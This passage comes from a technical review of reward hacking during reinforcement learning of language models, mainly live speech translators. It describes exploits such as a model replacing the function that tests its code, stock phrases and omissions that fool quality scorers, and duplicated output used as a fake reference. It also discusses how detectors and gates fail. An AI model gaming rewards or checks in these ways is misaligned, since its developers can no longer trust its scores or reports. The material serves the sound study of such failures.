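Once a detector flags an output, the training program can subtract points from its reward or exclude it from the update. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compared these options on programming problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, could earn full marks by replacing the function that tested its code. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09% of answers. Without a safeguard, the model learned the exploit within about 100 steps in every run, and the finished models used it in 79% of answers.

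With a perfect detector, hacking fell to about zero with a penalty and to 0.9% with screening, which leaves flagged outputs out. The models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Screening was slightly weaker because it only withholds the reward for cheating. It didn't discourage the model from writing its own test functions alongside correct answers, so the model continued to do so.

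Real detectors make mistakes, so the researchers also reversed some of the perfect detector's verdicts. A penalty can then be too small. In their set-up, a correct answer earned 3 points, any properly formatted answer earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. If the detector catches 90% of hacks, the average hack earns

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest wrong answer earns only 0.5, so training still favours hacking over failing. In one run with this detector, hacking took over. Raising the penalty to 4 would reduce the average hack's reward to −0.1. With a detector that catches 70% of hacks, the penalty would have to exceed about 4.3. But a larger penalty takes more reward away from honest answers that the detector flags by mistake.

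Screening can fail when the detector discards more than half of the outputs, because the few hacks it misses then make up a larger share of what remains and can dominate the update. Across all the detectors, hacking exceeded 20% in four runs with screening and one with a penalty.

Inaccurate detectors also made the models worse at programming. When a detector wrongly flags an honest solution, a penalty under GRPO discourages the good code in it, while screening only discards the solution. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (plausible range 0.3 to 4.3), a noticeable difference on a test where the untrained model solved about 12%.

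Overall accuracy poorly predicted whether a detector would stop the hacking. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, was right about 80% of the time, yet no run with a probe-based penalty learned to hack. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training but flagged 85% to 95% of the hacks. Using the judge for a penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening learned to hack. The judge's many false alarms noticeably reduced programming ability in both cases.

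*Steering RL Training* ran each setting three times, and the results varied widely. In most runs, hacking either disappeared or reached 40% to 60%. If a safeguard fails in one run out of three, there is a 67% chance that a single run will show no hacking, and a 30% chance that none of three runs will. Most of the translation experiments report one result per setting, so a training method that looked safe in them may have done so by chance.

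Other studies broadly support these findings. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that penalties reduced hacking while performance on the real task kept improving, and that larger penalties worked better than small ones. Removing hacked examples from the fine-tuning data beforehand kept hacking near zero throughout. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a later version of the programming study, added a medical chatbot rewarded partly for flattery, and its best safeguards again matched the results of training without a loophole. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that a detector that is highly accurate in tests can still fail once a model trains against it.

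It is unclear how far the results extend to other models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly on a different set of about 750 programming problems unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. The programming researchers also had hidden tests that identified exactly which answers were hacks. A translation team could flag empty output, repeated phrases and unmatched sentences with similar confidence, but it has no equally dependable way to detect a fluent sentence with one clause missing.

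## Does adding an opposing reward stop the exploit?

When ByteDance trained its translator with a quality reward as well as the time reward, BLEURT returned almost to its starting level. *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* describes the quality reward as "adversarial or complementary" and treats such rewards as essential for preventing reward hacking. By "adversarial", ByteDance means an *opposing reward*, a term that falls when the policy exploits another term, rather than the usual machine learning sense of a second network trained to work against the first. A translator that leaves out half a sentence to finish on time loses quality reward.

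### Where the shortening stops

Suppose a policy can save time by cutting parts of a translation, and $s$ is the number of seconds it saves. Its total reward is

$$R(s) = w_S\,S(s) + w_Q\,Q(s)$$

where $S$ is the speed reward, $Q$ is the quality score, and $w_S$ and $w_Q$ are their weights. Another cut pays off as long as it adds more weighted speed than it takes away in weighted quality. Shortening therefore stops where the two are equal:

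$$w_S\,\frac{dS}{ds} = -\,w_Q\,\frac{dQ}{ds}$$

In this made-up example, a translation lasts ten seconds, each second saved earns 1 point, and the policy makes the cheapest cuts first.

| Second saved | What the policy cuts | Quality points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Filler phrases | 0.2 |
| 2nd | A repeated point | 0.6 |
| 3rd | An example | 1.4 |
| 4th | The main clause | 3.0 |

With equal weights, the policy saves two seconds and keeps the example, because cutting it would gain 1 point and lose 1.4. If the designer doubles the quality weight, cutting the repeated point would lose 1.2 points, so the policy cuts only the filler. If the designer halves the quality weight instead, the policy cuts the example too. Ouyang and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off in their live translator, whose reward also withholds credit for speed when quality is too low. Averaged over five training runs,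 lowering the latency weight from 0.5 to 0.2 made the translator slower, and raising it made it faster but less accurate.

The quality weight does little to prevent cuts that barely lower the quality score. Suppose the third second contains a condition, "if the tests succeed", and the scorer takes off only 0.05 points when it is missing. The policy will cut the condition unless the quality weight is at least 20 times the speed weight, even if the omission badly misleads the listener. If the scorer takes off nothing, no quality weight will prevent the cut.

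Solving the equation also gives only the nearest stopping point. A ruined translation has little quality left to lose, so suppose each of the last six one-second cuts lowers quality by only 0.1 points. Cutting two seconds gains 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points, but cutting all ten gains 10 − 5.8 = 4.2. A policy that shortens its output gradually may never get that far, because the third and fourth cuts lower its reward, but one that sometimes produces nothing could learn that this earns more. ByteDance's time reward avoids this problem because it gives no extra reward for shortening a translation that is already on time.

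An opposing reward can also be too small to have much effect. Tan and colleagues blame the difficulty of balancing rewards for instability and reward hacking in ByteDance's earlier work, but one of their own terms is very small. Their repetition penalty applies only to overlap above 65% between neighbouring pieces of output, and its weight is 0.05, so it can never exceed 0.0175, on a scale where COMET runs from 0 to 1. If repeating a phrase raised COMET by 0.02, the model would still gain reward by repeating it. Repetition probably lowers COMET in most cases, so the penalty may not be the only deterrent.

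### A reward for waiting and a reward for speaking

ByteDance's system includes a pair of rewards for deciding when to speak. For each chunk of audio, the training data contain a reference output, which is empty if the speaker hasn't yet completed a unit of meaning. The two rewards are

$$r^{l}_t = \mathbb{1}[\,|y_t| = 0\,]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\,|y^*_t| = 0\,], \qquad r^{s}_t = \mathbb{1}[\,|y_t| > 0\,]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\,|y^*_t| > 0\,]$$

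where $|y_t|$ and $|y^*_t|$ are the lengths of the system's output and the reference, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The first reward pays for staying silent when the reference is silent, and the second pays for speaking when the reference speaks. If the reference is silent, the waiting reward is the only step-by-step reward that counts. If it speaks, the system adds up the rewards for speaking, quality, duration and format.

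Suppose a passage has ten chunks and the reference speaks in chunks 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a weight of 1 on each reward, four simple policies would earn the following.

| Policy | Waiting reward | Speaking reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Always speaking | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Same timing as the reference | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| One chunk later than the reference | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A policy that always waits or always speaks earns less than one that follows the reference. The two rewards never conflict within a chunk because only one of them can apply, whereas speed and quality can conflict in any chunk. The weights matter when the policy can't tell whether the meaning is complete. If the chance that the reference speaks is $p$, speaking earns $p\,w_s$ on average and waiting earns $(1-p)\,w_l$. With equal weights, the policy should speak when $p$ is above one half. If the waiting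 reward has twice the weight, it should speak when $p$ is above two thirds. The real thresholds also depend on the other rewards and on how ByteDance normalises them.

The last row of the table shows that a translator always running one chunk late scores lower than one that never speaks, even though it could convey everything the speaker said. The quality reward wouldn't make up the difference, because it compares each chunk with the reference for the same chunk. The whole-passage quality reward, which ByteDance adds in the second stage of training, can give credit for late content. The speaking reward is also the same for "well" as for a translation, so the quality reward has to discourage filler. Cheng's team didn't test this pair of rewards separately, so its contribution to the finished system is unknown.

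### The opposing reward can be hacked too

In written translation, adding a second quality score has sometimes worked well. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reason about a text before translating it. When they rewarded only COMET or a similar neural score, that score rose while BLEU fell quickly. They attribute this to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. Both exploits reduce the overlap in word sequences with the reference translation, which BLEU measures, so the researchers added BLEU to the reward. Both scores then rose.

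The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added reward, because the models that improved had first learned from about 7,000 worked examples, while the model trained on the neural score alone had not. The rise in both scores is also unsurprising, because training rewarded both.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) added opposing rewards one at a time, so their results show how the exploit changed with each addition. They trained LLaMAX, an open model that translates about 100 languages, on texts without reference translations. MetricX scored each output against the source. The table shows the results, and its last column gives scores from a version of BLEU designed for many languages. The reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

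| Reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length (tokens) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 |
| MetricX and a language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 |

MetricX measures whether two texts mean the same thing but not whether the output is in the requested language. Training on it alone produced a model that nearly always used the wrong language. Adding the language check, which gives such outputs the lowest possible score of −25, fixed this. But the translations were still too long, and BLEU was lower than before training. LLaMAX's translations were even longer to begin with, so the extra length was not a new exploit, but MetricX did little to correct it.

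The third reward uses a program that pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. It combines $P$, the share of the translation's words that have a partner, with $R$, the share of the source's words that have one:

$$r_{\text{match}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a translation skips three words of a ten-word source and matches the other seven, $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.7 and the reward is 0.82. If it matches all ten but adds four extra words, the reward is 0.83. This term has a weight of 20, so either error lowers the total reward by the equivalent of about 3.5 points on MetricX's 25-point scale. Unlike ByteDance's time reward, it penalises both omissions and additions.

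Word matching also has a loophole, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. The reward therefore encourages translations that mix the two languages. The ordinary language check often missed these mixtures, so the researchers added another program that removes foreign passages before the words are matched.

Raising the weight of the matching reward from 0 to 20 increased BLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, but at 25 BLEU fell to 16.7. COMET, a neural metric, was highest at a weight of 5. Adding the matching reward at its final weight lowered COMET slightly while greatly improving BLEU, so a team that chose its reward by COMET might have left out the matching reward, which fixed the length.

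Human judges preferred the final combination's translations to the original model's in 42% of comparisons from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, and judged the two equally good in 34%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%.

One exploit in *Mending the Holes* depended on how MetricX receives its input. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference translation, which normally follows the output in the same text. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write its translation twice in every output, so that the second copy served as a reference for the first, but the larger models did not do this.

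### Why "Yes, I understand" scored so well

In Ouyang and colleagues' live translator, the quality reward should have opposed the reward for speed, but a stock phrase such as "Yes, I understand" could earn both. The model can say such a phrase without waiting to hear what the speaker means, and MetricX scored these phrases too highly, partly because of the older matching program.

The mwersegmenter program always splits the output into one piece per reference sentence, choosing the splits that leave the fewest word differences from the reference. These forced matches wouldn't have mattered if MetricX had scored them low, so the exploit required a fault in each program.

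The replacement, SEGALE, splits the output into sentences and matches them by meaning to the reference sentences. Any unmatched sentence, in either the output or the reference, gets the team's penalty score of −25.

Suppose ten translated sentences each score −3, and the model replaces one of them with a stock phrase that scores −0.53. Under forced matching, the average improves from −3 to −2.75. If SEGALE detects the mismatch, it leaves both the stock phrase and the missing reference sentence unmatched, and each scores −25. With the nine remaining scores of −3, the average falls to −7.

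The team published two examples of the stock phrases but no count of them under either program, so it isn't clear how common they were. SEGALE also can't detect when a translated sentence lacks only one clause, because the sentence still matches a source sentence. Detecting that omission depends on MetricX.

### Choosing a better quality scorer

Ouyang's team also compared six quality rewards for English-to-Chinese translation. To see their effects clearly, the researchers left out the latency reward in these runs. Two of the rewards were MetricX and COMET. The other four were:

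- Seed-X-RM, a reward model that ByteDance trained for translation
- M-Prometheus, a language model trained to judge text in many languages
- MQM, in which a general language model looks for translation errors eight times and the program averages its scores
- VIP-LLM, in which a language model reasons about whether a translation meets the criteria for VIP, the human measure of content conveyed, and the program takes the majority of four yes-or-no answers

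The researchers scored each trained model with COMET, MetricX, BLEURT and BLEU. Models trained with MetricX, COMET, MQM and VIP-LLM as rewards scored similarly, with MetricX slightly ahead on most measures. The researchers then paid people from their university lab to rate these models on the VIP criteria, and the model trained with MetricX did best.

VIP-LLM's loss is surprising because its prompt described the same criteria that the people used. Its yes-or-no answers may have given the model less information to learn from, since they can't distinguish a slightly flawed translation from a useless one. Comparing scorers by their average results also isn't enough, because MetricX was the best reward of the four but was also the one that gave stock phrases nearly perfect marks.

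### Retraining the scorer as the policy changes

A fixed scorer can't adapt when the policy finds a loophole, so some researchers retrain the scorer. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this adversarial method at the Chinese video company Bilibili to translate informal Chinese subtitles into English. They treated GPT-4o's translations as strong and those of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as weak, then trained a reward model to score the strong ones higher.

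The reward model picked the strong translation 99.5% of the time. But when the smaller model was trained against it, that model learned to add content that wasn't in the source, and the reward kept rising. It ended up worse than with supervised fine-tuning on the same texts. The only mistakes in the reward model's training data were the original model's, so it wasn't trained to recognise new ones. Its high accuracy may also have come partly from differences in style between the two translators, which would be a poor guide to quality.

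RIVAL treats training as a game between the reward model $r$ and the policy $\pi$:

$$\min_{r}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_\pi)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{strong}})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the source text, $y_\pi$ is the policy's translation and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong one. The policy tries to close the gap between their scores, while the reward model tries to widen it. In each round, the researchers:

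1. collect translations from the current policy and discard those that are already close to the strong ones
2. retrain the reward model to prefer the strong translations, mixing in some of the policy's earlier outputs so that it doesn't forget old exploits
3. freeze the reward model and train the policy against it with GRPO

GPT-4o rated the subtitle translations 3.13 out of 4 on average before training and 3.46 after supervised fine-tuning. RIVAL scored 3.26 in its first round, 3.68 in its second and 3.53 in its third, so retraining the reward model helped once, but the next round lost some of the gain. The first-round figure may be unreliable, because three of its four component scores are identical to the untrained model's. GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the policy was learning to match, so its ratings may be biased towards its own style. However, the team found that they agreed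 closely with those of three people.

The team then gave the reward model a second task, predicting each translation's BLEU score, and added this prediction to the reward. The table shows the effect on English-to-Chinese news. Each pair gives BLEU, then COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. The untrained model scored 31.50 / 65.41, and the supervised fine-tuned model scored 38.77 / 71.39.

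| Round | Strong-versus-weak reward only | With predicted BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 33.34 / 69.64 | 34.76 / 69.12 |
| Second | 31.74 / 70.83 | 38.62 / 69.72 |
| Third | 30.14 / 71.91 | 39.39 / 72.60 |

With the first reward alone, BLEU fell in each later round and ended below the untrained model's, while COMETKiwi rose. With predicted BLEU added, both scores rose. Retraining the scorer was therefore not enough to keep the scores from diverging without an opposing reward. Li and colleagues suggest that BLEU fell because the translations used freer wording with the same meaning. That may be true, but they report no human ratings of these news translations to confirm it.

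Training also made the model worse at languages it wasn't being trained on. For English to German, BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 after three rounds with both rewards, though supervised fine-tuning lowered it more, to 22.16.

The method takes a lot of computation and data. The reward model had 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the policy, and the team trained it on 64 processors, compared with 8 for the policy. The subtitle experiments used 60,000 examples for each model, and the reward model needs fresh translations and more training in every round. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero, so the results don't show whether keeping the policy closer to its starting point would have reduced this retraining. A live version would need translations with good timing as well as good wording, which are much harder to collect.

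### Training against many possible rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng avoid choosing a single opposing reward. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and train the new policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\ J(\pi, R)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible rewards and $J$ is the average reward the policy earns. The researchers derived a formula for the worst-case reward, so there is no need to train a network to find it. Other things being equal, this reward gives low scores to whatever the new policy does more often than the base policy did. If a translator starts saying "Yes, I understand" all the time, the worst-case reward gives the phrase a low score, even if the proxy gives it a high one.

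Substituting this formula into the objective gives the lower limit on true improvement that the researchers also proved. Training therefore raises the guaranteed minimum improvement, but only under several assumptions.

The true reward has to be in the set, so the designer must choose a suitable correlation. This choice can decide whether a change looks safe. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a $\chi^2$ of 2, the guaranteed change in true reward is +0.46 if the correlation is 0.9 and −0.52 if it is 0.4. The researchers know of no principled way to choose the value. They tried several in each of their five test environments and settled on values from 0.3 to 0.9.

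The limit still doesn't cover behaviour that the base policy never showed. The training program also relies on another network to estimate how much more often the new policy does each thing than the base policy did. The researchers found that an earlier method had trained its version of this network too little, which let policies drift into unfamiliar behaviour. A variant of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time in a traffic simulation. This makes the worst case easier to interpret, but the variant did worse when the true reward included features it hadn't trained on.

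In tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy and language-model training, the main method had the best worst-case reward. On the true reward, it was competitive with earlier methods but not clearly better. The worst-case result is partly expected, because the method trains the policy to improve worst-case reward. But the method also did well in the traffic and pandemic tests when the researchers drew 1,000 possible rewards at random for each of several correlations.

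Nobody has reported using this method for live translation, and it would probably stop stock phrases more easily than omissions. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives an unrelated stock phrase in 0.1% of its outputs and training raises this to 6%. If we count only whether an output contains such a phrase, the $\chi^2$ is about 3.5. If the model already omits something in 6% of its outputs and training raises this to 12%, the $\chi^2$ is only 0.06. The number of bad translations rises by about the same amount in both cases, but the penalty is far smaller for the omissions.

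## Do caps, gates or dropping the speed reward work better?

Adding a quality reward to a speed reward discourages fast, bad translations but doesn't rule them out, because a policy can still score higher overall if it gains more from speed than it loses in quality. *SeqPO-SiMT* limits this by capping the speed reward, so that going faster than a set point earns nothing more. Other teams withhold the speed reward from bad translations, score unfinished translations for quality, or train without a speed reward.

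### Withholding credit for speed

Ouyang and colleagues call their method Hierarchical Policy Optimization (HPO). It gates the speed reward sentence by sentence. For sentence $k$, the program calculates a MetricX score $q_k$, from −25 to 0, and then a delay $l_k$:

$$l_k = \begin{cases} \mathrm{LAAL}_k & \text{if } q_k \ge -5 \\ 10 \text{ seconds} & \text{if } q_k < -5 \end{cases}$$

A sentence that scores below −5 therefore counts as ten seconds late, no matter how early it came. The program averages quality and delay over all the sentences in a stretch of speech, normalises both averages within the group, and subtracts half the normalised delay from the normalised quality.

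Suppose a speech has two sentences. One model translates both well, each with a delay of 1.5 seconds. A second model translates one sentence with the same quality and delay but outputs junk for the other after 0.2 seconds. Without the gate, the second model's average delay is 0.85 seconds, which looks better than the first model's 1.5. With the gate, the junk counts as 10 seconds late, so the second model's average rises to 5.75 seconds.

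The team also tried gating whole stretches of speech by their average quality, which lets some junk through. If nine sentences score −3 and a junk sentence scores −15, the average is −4.2, so the whole stretch passes. The model gains speed by writing junk, since the average delay is 1.37 seconds but would be 2.35 seconds under the sentence-level gate.

HPO's printed formula divides the delay by the spread of the quality scores instead of the spread of the delays. This is probably a misprint, because the paper describes normalising the two separately. If the program followed the printed formula, speed would count for more whenever the translations in a group were about equally good.

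### How the gate performed

At delays of about 1.5 seconds, HPO scored up to 7 COMET points higher than the strongest earlier system. Ouyang's team trained the same English-to-Chinese model with four rewards to find out how much the gate contributed. All four normalise quality and delay separately. COMET scores in this comparison run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Delay (seconds) | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
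| SFT only | 1.22 | 0.735 | 44.5 |
| Normalised sum | 1.56 | 0.798 | 41.1 |
| Normalised sum with a cap on speed | 1.81 | 0.806 | 42.2 |
| Gate on the whole stretch of speech | 1.54 | 0.816 | 42.8 |
| Gate on each sentence (HPO) | 1.38 | 0.823 | 43.4 |

In this test, the sentence-level gate improved the balance between speed and quality, with the shortest delay and the highest scores of the four rewards. But even the plain sum made the model slower than the fine-tuned one and raised its COMET score, so training without the gate had not traded quality for speed.

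Some of the difference in delay may come from omissions, because the team's evaluation also counts any skipped or unmatched sentence as 10 seconds late. If 2% fewer sentences went unmatched, the average delay would fall by about 0.17 seconds, which is the whole gap between HPO and the plain sum.

The cap in the table comes from *SeqPO-SiMT*, which sets it to the chunk size. When Ouyang's team did the same, training was unstable, and they completed a run only after reducing the cap to a third of that. The comparison may not be a fair test of the cap, because the team describes applying it to the normalised delay, which matches the published formula but is probably not what the *SeqPO-SiMT* researchers did. If the cap was 1.12, the chunk length in seconds, only about two translations in a group of 16 would be slow enough for their delay to affect the reward. At a third of that, about six would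 be. Such weak pressure for speed could explain why the capped model was the slowest.

The team then varied the gate's settings, averaging five training runs for each. Raising the threshold to −3 made the model much slower. Even the finished HPO model averaged only −3.21 on the test talks, so many of its sentences would fall below that threshold and get no speed reward. Thresholds of −7 and −9 made the model faster but less accurate.

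Lowering the maximum delay from 10 seconds to 5 also reduced quality, probably because it made waiting less worthwhile. Suppose a sentence has an 80% chance of passing the gate if the model speaks after 1.5 seconds. Its expected delay is

$$0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.2 \text{ seconds}$$

Waiting another second lowers the model's expected delay if the chance of passing rises above 91%. With a maximum of 5 seconds, speaking early has an expected delay of only 2.2 seconds, so waiting until 2.5 seconds would lose reward for speed even if the sentence were certain to pass. Doubling the maximum from 10 to 20 seconds changed little in the team's tests. In this example, it would lower the required chance only from 91% to 85%.

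### The jump at the threshold

At the threshold, a tiny improvement in quality can raise the reward a lot. Suppose a stretch has ten sentences, and average quality varies by 0.5 points and average delay by 0.5 seconds within the group. Raising one sentence's quality score from −5.1 to −5.0 improves the reward by about 0.87, almost all of it from the delay term. Raising another from −3 to −1 improves it by only 0.4, although the listener would notice that change far more. The gate therefore rewards lifting sentences just over the threshold. It also magnifies scoring errors, since a mistake of 0.1 points can change a sentence's delay by more than eight seconds.

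Above the threshold, the reward is an ordinary weighted sum again. A sentence that loses a minor clause, lowering its quality score from −2 to −4, still gets full credit for speed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that HPO slightly increases the risk of omissions. The gate also fails completely when the scorer fails, as it did when MetricX rated the stock phrases almost perfect.

A gate can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. If no answer in a group passes and the whole reward depends on passing, every answer scores zero. HPO avoids this by keeping the quality reward outside the gate, so a sentence that improves from −15 to −6 still earns more.

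Researchers have used gates outside translation too. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends gating on correctness when a model hacks a reward with several objectives. NVIDIA's gated brevity reward for mathematics follows the same principle. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long answers with evidence it gathers using tools such as search, and rewards tool use only when the final judgment is correct. The model searched too little when it was rewarded only for the final judgment. Rewarding tool use without the gate was too easy to exploit, and the model searched too much.

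A gate can lower a reward instead of removing it entirely. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a detector to lower the reward of suspected exploits by an adjustable amount. Among high-scoring outputs, the original rewards for genuine answers and exploits differed by only 0.02. After gating, genuine answers kept 78% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. Moderate gating reduced hacking and made the models more useful, but gating that was too severe also suppressed good answers. The best severity was higher for cheating on programming tasks than for flattery or excessive length.

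### Holding the model near its starting point

Instead of changing the speed reward, a designer can limit how far the model moves from its original behaviour. *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* uses an *adaptive KL penalty*, whose weight $\beta$ changes at each training step $s$:

$$\beta_{s+1} = \beta_s\,(1 + K_\beta\, e_s), \qquad e_s = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)$$

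$\beta$ rises when the model has drifted further than the target, which pulls it back, and falls when the model is closer than the target, which lets it change more. The constant $K_\beta$ sets how fast $\beta$ adjusts. ByteDance chose an adjustable penalty because its model produces long sequences of text and audio tokens, and the KL divergence adds up over every token, so it is hard to control with a fixed weight.

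The clip limits how fast $\beta$ can change. If $K_\beta$ were 0.1, $\beta$ could rise by at most 2% per step, so it would take 35 steps to double whether the model had drifted to twice the target or ten times it. A model that found an exploit quickly could learn much of it in that time.

Whatever its weight, the penalty is also worse at preventing shortcuts the original model already takes, such as skipping a phrase, than at preventing new kinds of nonsense.

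Cheng's team reports that the translator remained vulnerable to reward hacking despite these measures, citing the model that shortened its speech by about a third. The team didn't publish a run without the penalty, so the penalty may still have limited the damage. Some newer systems rely on the penalty much less. Ouyang's team gave it a fixed weight of 0.01, while Kyutai's system and SimPOTrans omit it.

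### Scoring the translation while the speaker is talking

Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, presented Hibiki-Zero at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its reward has no delay term. Instead, the training program stops the clock after every eight words of the source speech and compares what the model has written so far with what it should have written by then. The reward at time $t$ is

$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{BLEU}(\hat y_t,\ y_t) + \alpha\,\mathrm{BLEU}(\hat y_T,\ y_T)$$

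Here $\hat y_t$ is the translation so far, and $y_t$ is the reference translation of every sentence the speaker has begun. The second term scores the finished translation. Kyutai set $\alpha$ to 0.4, normalised the rewards at each time within a group of four translations, and credited each output token with the sum of the later rewards.

This rewards speed because BLEU penalises a text that is shorter than its reference. Suppose the speaker is partway through a sentence whose translation has 12 words. The table gives the reward for three policies, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. All three finish the sentence correctly, apart from any junk they have already written.

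| Written so far | BLEU so far | Final BLEU | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 correct words | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 9 correct words | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 6 correct words and 6 junk words | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

A faster correct translation earns more. Junk raises the partial score slightly, from 0.37 to 0.42, because it makes the text longer. But the model can't delete what it has written, so the junk lowers every later score and the final one. In this example, the junk would earn more at the halfway point only if $\alpha$ were below about 0.1, and even then it would lose reward later. This improves on a lag score, which can't distinguish correct words from junk.

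The next table compares Hibiki-Zero with the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. The short recordings last 2 to 20 seconds, and the long ones average about 45 seconds. Delay is measured in seconds using LAAL.

| Source language | BLEU, short | Delay, short | BLEU, long | Delay, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 34.3 → 35.0 | 4.0 → 2.8 | 31.0 → 30.6 | 6.9 → 6.1 |
| Spanish | 33.9 → 33.8 | 4.2 → 3.1 | 32.9 → 32.3 | 6.7 → 5.6 |
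| Portuguese | 34.0 → 33.6 | 4.3 → 3.0 | 33.7 → 33.2 | 7.3 → 6.3 |
| German | 28.1 → 28.7 | 3.7 → 2.8 | 30.6 → 29.1 | 7.0 → 5.9 |

The model became about a second faster with little change in BLEU, except on long German recordings. COMET, which was not part of the reward, rose in some languages and fell in others. But fine-tuning had made the model slower, and on long recordings Hibiki-Zero is only 0.1 to 0.7 seconds faster than the version before fine-tuning, with BLEU 0.5 to 1.5 points lower.

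Hibiki-Zero also got worse at imitating the speaker's voice, which the reward did not measure. An automatic measure of voice similarity fell by 3 to 5 points out of 100 in every language. Kyutai also shrank the model before reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the drop. Human listeners rated the sound and the voice but not the accuracy, so there is no human evidence on whether the faster translations left anything out.

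Changing $\alpha$ has much the same effect as changing the weight on speed. In Kyutai's tests, higher values gave better but slower translations, and lower values gave faster ones with a limited loss of quality. When the program compared every partial translation with the translation of the whole speech, quality and delay both increased. Kyutai thinks this reference set such a high standard for early partial translations that the scores didn't clearly separate faster translations from slower ones.

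Reinforcement learning also couldn't teach timing that the model had never tried. Kyutai normally starts from a model trained on examples in which the translation of a sentence often begins before the sentence ends. When Kyutai started from a model that always waited for the end, training reduced the delay, but only to about 6 seconds, which is far longer than usual.

### Training without a reward for speed

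*SimPOTrans*, by Tan and colleagues, has neither a delay score nor a reward for partial translations. The researchers start with a model that translates complete recordings and first use reinforcement learning to raise its COMET score. They then feed it speech in two-second chunks, let it write something or nothing after each chunk, and score the combined text at the end. The reward in this last stage is

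$$R = \mathrm{COMET} - 0.2\,\max(0,\ 0.9 - M) - 0.05\,P$$

where $M$ measures how closely the translation follows the word order of the source and $P$ measures excessive repetition between neighbouring pieces of output.

Chunk length controls the delay. A word spoken at a random moment waits an average of one second to reach the model with two-second chunks, and 2.5 seconds with five-second chunks. After training, a user can choose any chunk length, and the researchers tested lengths from 1 to 5 seconds. The model can't change the chunk length, so it can't exploit this setting to earn reward.

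*SimPOTrans* had higher COMET and MetricX scores than three other systems across the tested range of delays in all three target languages. One of those systems was HPO, which Tan's team retrained with the same data and language model. On conference talks translated into German, *SimPOTrans* scored 0.87 on COMET with a delay of 1.6 seconds. The only better entry in a 2026 competition for fast systems scored 0.93 at 2.0 seconds, but it also used text from the speakers' documents. These comparisons favour *SimPOTrans* because COMET was its training reward. Its BLEU scores were much lower than the other systems', and researchers disagree about whether that is a sign of reward hacking.

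The final training stage was essential because, before it, the model did badly on partial speech and longer chunks didn't reliably improve its translations. Training with one-second chunks gave the model too little context, while training with three-second chunks made it poor at short delays. The repetition penalty improved results fairly consistently. The word-order reward had mixed effects by itself, but using both worked best.

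Without a speed reward, a model can exploit the remaining rewards by waiting. If it writes nothing until the last chunk, it can translate with the whole sentence available, follow the source's word order and repeat nothing, so it should get a higher reward than a model that translates as it goes. The reported delays show that the finished model didn't do this. One likely reason is that the starting model had learned to translate whatever it received, so it rarely produced no output, and training can only reinforce behavior that occurs. Training for longer, or starting from a model that waits more often, might lead to this exploit.

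The tests cover only written output. Fixed chunks can also split a phrase or word, and Tan and colleagues suggest that future work place the boundaries at natural breaks.

### Imitating a model that hears ahead

*DIAL-S2ST* (Choi, Ahn and Chung, 2026) uses no rewards. It starts with two copies of Hibiki, Kyutai's earlier French-to-English translator. One copy, the *teacher*, receives audio from up to two seconds further into the recording than the other, the *student*, so it can already produce words the student would normally wait for. Training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's, so the student learns to say those words sooner.

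Sometimes the teacher can predict a word only because it has access to later audio. Training the student to match that prediction would teach it to guess. The researchers therefore ignore any moment at which the KL divergence between the teacher and student exceeds 10. If the teacher is certain of a word, this means the student gives that word a probability below about 1 in 22,000. Without this rule, BLEU fell from 34.4 to 33.1 at nearly the same delay.

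The student learns through an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters added to the frozen model. During training, the researchers match the adapter's strength to how much future audio the teacher receives. A user can then choose a speed by changing the strength, and at zero the system is exactly the original Hibiki.

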